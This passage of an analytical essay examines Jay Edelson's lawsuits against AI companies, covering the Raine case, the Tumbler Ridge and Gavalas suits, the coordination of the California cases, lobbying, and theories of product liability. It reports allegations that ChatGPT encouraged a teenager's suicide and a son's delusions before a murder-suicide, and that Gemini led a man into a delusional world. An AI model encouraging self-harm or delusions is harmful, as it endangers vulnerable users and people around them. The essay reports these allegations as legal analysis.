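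The firm's claim of influence is plausible because Hawley chaired the hearing and sponsored both bills, and the AI LEAD Act followed within two weeks. But Garcia had been campaigning longer than the Raines, and nobody outside the Senate can say how much each family's testimony mattered. Neither bill had become law by early 2026, when *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer group Public Citizen, said that Congress had "failed to regulate AI in any meaningful way."

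Edelson PC says it has worked with California Governor Gavin Newsom, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office and state senators on chatbot safety legislation, but it does not say which bills it worked on or what it changed. Legislators introduced the state's two main chatbot safety bills early in 2025, before Adam died, so the firm cannot have inspired them, though it may have helped later.

Newsom signed one of the two, SB 243, in October 2025. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. He vetoed the stricter AB 1064, which would have kept many such chatbots away from children, saying the bill might amount to a ban on minors using these tools. *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project,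 attributed the veto to industry lobbying.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). His office had earlier taken advice from Edelson PC on legislation, but this does not show that the firm was involved in the lawsuit.

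### What Edelson stands to gain

Laws like the AI LEAD Act would create more cases for lawyers like Edelson. Altman once called him a "leech tarted up as a freedom fighter", a remark repeated in AIChief's *Unfiltered Disregard*, and the financial point behind the insult is fair. Edelson PC works entirely for contingency fees, and every interview about the Raines also advertises the firm. On the page where it describes Adam's death, the firm also asks readers whether they have a claim against a chatbot company.

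Edelson usually responds to critics by saying that he likes technology. "We do not believe that we're an anti-tech firm at all," he told Lawdragon. He said the firm was an early user of AI, with its own head of AI and in-house tool, and that he had often publicly sided with the technology industry in legal disputes. This is a good reply to the claim that he wants to abolish chatbots, but it does not address the charge that he profits from suing over them.

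He gave a better answer in the same interview, saying he wanted to look back on his career and know that "If we hadn't brought this case, other things wouldn't have happened." He also said he is drawn to cases that other firms avoid because nobody can predict what the courts will do. A lawyer interested only in money could find safer work, although unusual cases can pay more than most.

His support for regulating his own profession also helps him, because the rules would bind his firm as well as its competitors. According to his Edelson PC biography, he has promoted laws against deceptive marketing to potential clients in mass lawsuits, and an Illinois bill to help clients find out whether their lawyer is mishandling their money.

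Edelson's financial interest matters more for some demands than for others. He would earn no fee from a parental alert, and a safer ChatGPT should mean fewer clients for him. He has much more to gain from a law that makes AI companies easier to sue, so his support for one deserves more skepticism. The case for such a law still depends on whether it would prevent deaths at a reasonable cost, regardless of what he would earn.

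### Lobbying by AI companies

AI companies have an equally obvious interest in limiting their liability, and Edelson regularly writes about their lobbying in his newsletter. There is plenty of evidence that the industry is spending heavily on politics.

Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025, the month the Raines sued. It opposes a patchwork of state AI rules. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it raised $125 million that year, according to Lapowsky. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill. By July 2026 the group still had $31.5 million after sending $20 million to two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Axios also found that candidates were not clearly winning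 or losing on AI alone.

OpenAI opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, a year after Altman told senators that the government should license companies building large AI models. He has since retreated from that proposal. But by early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child safety group, were backing a California ballot measure that would require age checks and other protections for children. Common Sense had earlier called OpenAI's rival version a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo", and other child safety groups criticized the joint measure.

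A federal law overriding state rules would matter more to Edelson than any single election. In mid-2026, Altman met House Speaker Mike Johnson about a draft bill that would override current and future state AI safety laws, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. Such a law would threaten claims like the Raines' only if Congress wrote it broadly enough to cover ordinary lawsuits over defective products.

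## How Edelson frames, values and multiplies cases against AI companies

Edelson has built his AI practice on ordinary lawsuits over defective products. In January 2026, he explained to Lawdragon how he chooses and prices them. "The key way to win is to keep the cases simple," he said. He thinks the law should treat a chatbot that contributes to a death like a self-driving car that malfunctions and kills someone.

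### Choosing and presenting a case

When deciding whether to sue, Edelson first asks whether an average person would care about the harm, and imagines explaining it to a 70-year-old uncle. His colleagues then try to talk the firm out of suing. For the Facebook face-recognition case, about ten lawyers and the firm's technologists looked for weaknesses. Edelson says the decision rests on instinct because nobody can calculate the result of an untested case. But he says a firm should sue only if it is very confident of winning before a jury.

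Edelson's example of good presentation is his firm's long series of lawsuits against social casinos, apps that sell virtual chips for slot machines but do not let players cash out their winnings. He said the courts at first thought the firm was "suing over smoke", although some players were losing their life savings. The firm began telling more of the players' personal stories and gave the court an iPad loaded with the apps, so that judges could see they were not children's games. He puts the recoveries at close to a billion dollars.

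The Raine complaint similarly uses Adam's messages to tell his personal story and to show jurors how the product behaved.

But Edelson probably overstates how much the iPad mattered. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that virtual casino chips were a "thing of value" under Washington State's gambling law, which lets people sue to recover what they lose in illegal games. Players could then win by showing what they had lost, without proving that an app had damaged their health. The Illinois law behind the Facebook settlement also set damages for each violation, but the Raines have no such law to rely on.

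### Pricing the first verdict

Edelson told Lawdragon that unsettled law "raises the stakes for the defendants, too". No jury had decided a case like Raine, so he expected a loss to hurt OpenAI far more than a normal verdict would, and he factors the company's fear of losing into the amount he asks for.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a family has a 40 percent chance of winning $20 million, so the case costs the company $8 million on average. If fifty similar families are waiting, and a win for the first would add $5 million to the price of settling with each of them, that win would cost the company another $250 million. At 40 percent odds, that adds $100 million to the average cost. The company might sensibly pay the first family much more than $8 million to avoid a trial.

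This is also why Edelson likes cases without "comps", meaning earlier settlements that the other side can point to. He believes other firms undervalue their cases, and a low settlement elsewhere would lower his own.

The method has limits. If a large settlement becomes public, the waiting families will know what to ask for, so the company may prefer to fight. The company pays the extra money to avoid a verdict, so a client who settles gives up the chance of one. The Raines want court orders changing ChatGPT, and Edelson wants his cases to matter, so both may have reasons to refuse a generous offer.

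A recent social media case gives a rough idea of what a first verdict is worth. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, and thousands of similar lawsuits are pending in the state, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The jury awarded $6 million, including punitive damages, according to The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. That is a trivial sum for either company, but in August Meta reached what *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls a landmark settlement with state attorneys general. The timing is consistent with Edelson's theory, although the states had been pursuing Meta for years before the verdict.

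### What the Anthropic settlement predicts

Edelson's favorite evidence for his method is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, agreed to pay over its use of copyrighted books. He told Lawdragon that he was one of the chief negotiators and that Anthropic paid because his side knew it could win at trial. His firm represented publishers, while two other firms led the case for the whole class of copyright owners.

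The Anthropic settlement is a poor guide to what a wrongful death case is worth. American copyright law lets a jury award between $750 and $150,000 for each work a defendant deliberately copied, without proof that the owner lost anything. The settlement covered roughly half a million books, at about $3,000 each. At the legal maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $75 billion. The judge had already ruled that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, and had certified a class, so a single trial could have decided all the owners' claims.

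In Raine, OpenAI faces no statute that fixes a sum for each death, and each family that sues must prove causation separately. Fifty verdicts the size of the one against Meta and YouTube would total $300 million, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay. A jury could put a much higher value on a child's death and add heavy punitive damages, but those amounts depend on evidence about Adam and about OpenAI's conduct, which the Anthropic case does not provide.

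Edelson also said the settlement gave him a framework that would make his other copyright cases easier. That is a safer claim.

### Product or service

Edelson's framing depends on whether ChatGPT is a product, which is unsettled. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article. Strict liability developed around physical goods, whereas ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user, so it looks more like an adviser.

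A 1991 case about a book also set an awkward precedent. A federal appeals court in California ruled against two people who had become gravely ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The judges held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, though they remarked that software that fails to work as designed might count as a product.

The most relevant ruling so far favors Edelson's side. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, described the decision as a sign that courts were becoming more willing to treat AI software as a product. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the case, went further, saying the ruling established that the model was a product and that its output was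 not protected speech.

That overstates a preliminary decision. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Her decision also does not bind a California judge.

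Her distinction creates a problem for the way Edelson presents Raine. The most moving evidence is what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, but OpenAI can argue that those words are ideas or expression. A jury would still hear them, but the legal claim has to rest on the decisions behind them. OpenAI's rules for handling self-harm and the chatbot's memory and humanlike manner are much easier to describe as design, which may be another reason the amended complaint puts so much weight on the change to the self-harm rule.

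### From a teenager's suicide to a school shooting

Edelson told Lawdragon that his firm had found many incidents involving adults, and that harm to third parties was "a whole universe" that Congress and the public did not yet know about. His later cases have shifted toward these kinds of harm.

In December 2025 the firm sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft for the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself in Connecticut. The estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was part of a conspiracy against him. The son's estate filed a separate federal lawsuit, which a judge refused to dismiss in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

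Gavalas v. Google followed in March 2026. Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew his 36-year-old son Jonathan into a delusional world and sent him, armed with knives, to a place near Miami International Airport. Jonathan attacked no one there and later died by suicide.

In April a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that her former partner used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports and harass her with them. According to Edelson PC's *Artificial Intelligence*, she says OpenAI's software deactivated his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" content and that a human reviewer restored it.

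On April 29 the firm filed seven lawsuits for families affected by the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Edelson PC (2026), the families allege that OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account eight months before the shooting, and that company leaders overruled staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI closed the account, and the shooter opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologized in the week before the lawsuits.

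The self-driving car comparison fits these cases less well because another person chose to commit the crime. In a separate lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

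In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI will struggle to claim ignorance if the allegations about its staff are true. Its stronger argument is that it had no duty to act, because American law does not generally require anyone to stop a stranger's crime. California made an exception in 1976 for psychotherapists whose patients threaten identifiable people, and the families may ask a court to extend a similar exception to AI companies. Edelson's uncle would easily understand the complaint, but it depends more on what OpenAI's managers knew than on how the company designed ChatGPT.

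The firm presents each of these cases as the first of its kind. Most of the claims are narrow enough to be plausible, and the lawyers who dispute its share of the credit agree that Raine was the first lawsuit against OpenAI. But Edelson PC wrongly takes credit for "the first wrongful death case against an AI company". The Character.AI lawsuit came ten months before Raine, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) credits Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project with the first such cases against generative AI companies. Edelson PC also wrongly claims to have filed the first copyright lawsuit, since artists and authors were already suing AI companies in 2023.

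### The mass-casualty forecast

In March 2026 Edelson told the technology news site TechCrunch to expect "so many other cases soon involving mass casualty events". He had some basis for this prediction, because his firm was suing Google over Jonathan Gavalas and its lawyers read chat logs that few outsiders see.

But the number of calls a law firm receives is a poor guide to how often chatbots cause harm, because people who blame a chatbot for a death will look for a lawyer known for such cases. Hundreds of people have contacted Jain too, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The calls show that many people believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative, but they don't establish that the chatbot was the cause.

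ChatGPT's number of users makes it especially hard to judge whether chatbots make attacks more likely. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Among that many people, some will commit terrible crimes, and some of those will have talked to ChatGPT first. To show that chatbots increase the risk, a researcher would need to compare users with similar people who did not use them.

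The forecast has held up well as a prediction about lawsuits. Edelson himself filed the seven Tumbler Ridge cases the following month. In September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more, and British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued in California as well. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

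Edelson's statement has much less support as a prediction about violence. The shootings at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University both happened before he made it. The lawsuits over them show that lawyers and governments are paying more attention to chatbots after an attack, but not whether attacks are becoming more frequent.

### The fight over coordination

Edelson's pricing works best if he controls the first trial, and in February 2026 he lost some of that control.

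Three months earlier, the Tech Justice Law Project and two law firms, the Social Media Victims Law Center and The Lanier Law Firm, had asked for coordination, the California procedure that puts similar lawsuits from different courts before one judge. They had just filed seven cases against OpenAI and wanted Raine included. Lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project had previously represented the Raines.

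OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the Adams estate, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it for 12 cases on February 3, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, perhaps including one that Murphy left out because he had no sign that the lawyers had given proper notice.

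The lawyers who wanted coordination had good practical reasons. They estimated that preparing the first eight cases would mean questioning at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Doing this once would save everyone money, and a single judge would not issue contradictory rulings. They also argued that coordination makes settlements more likely. Coordination would also give them some influence over the oldest and best-known case and a chance to lead the whole litigation, though they did not mention this.

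OpenAI would also benefit from having its employees questioned only once. More important, it gained time, because Murphy's order stayed all twelve cases until a new judge took over. This made OpenAI's earlier request for a pause unnecessary. The two sides still had to negotiate over existing discovery disputes, but neither could ask a judge to settle them. Coordination also meant that a less sympathetic case than Raine might go to trial first.

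If the cases were coordinated, the Raines could lose their head start of more than two months and the simplicity that Edelson values. The other lawyers told the court that discovery had not begun in any of the cases, but OpenAI had already asked the Raines for the records of Adam's memorial services. In the request for coordination, the lawyers attributed Adam's death to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", the same phrase they used for the other deaths, although his parents' case is about dependence and encouragement.

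Coordination was probably the right decision for the courts, since the cases involve the same company, the same model and similar claims. It may even help the Raines, because OpenAI will find it harder to argue that Adam's case was exceptional if dozens of families describe the same pattern. The procedure does not require a joint trial, so the judge could still try Raine first and on its own.

### The position in December 2026

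Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the coordinated cases. At a July 24 hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of lawsuits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Swift expected the litigation to last for years. Only 19 lawsuits had formally joined the coordinated cases when The Lanier Law Firm announced its appointment in August. The Tech Justice Law Project and its partners filed four more in October, and Bernard and Hendrix reported that the organization expected those to join too.

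In early August, Schulman approved a leadership team the plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed. It has four co-lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned that he would restructure the team if the lawyers failed to cooperate. Rachel Lanier, who co-led the trial team against Meta and YouTube, is one of the four leaders. It is unclear whether Edelson holds any of the other ten positions. Raine appears to have no trial date, more than 15 months after the parents sued.

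Edelson has more freedom in federal court, where he filed the Gavalas and Tumbler Ridge cases. California's coordination procedure does not apply there, though federal judges have other ways to combine cases. Gavalas or Tumbler Ridge could reach a jury before Raine does.

State governments are also putting pressure on OpenAI. Edelson PC says it represents state attorneys general in cases over AI products that harm teenagers, but does not name the states. Its work for Minnesota and Utah against TikTok is better documented. *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*, a Bloomberg Law article, cites contracts the outlet obtained and reports that the firm typically works for a 20 percent contingency fee.

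Some of the states suing OpenAI have turned to firms other than Edelson's. Florida hired Keller Postman for the lawsuit it filed in June 2026, according to the firm's *Florida Files First in the Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* shows that Iowa, one of eight states that sued in October, had sought permission to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave. State consumer protection laws often set a penalty for each violation, and a state need not prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. In that respect, the states' lawsuits look more like Edelson's past victories than Raine does.
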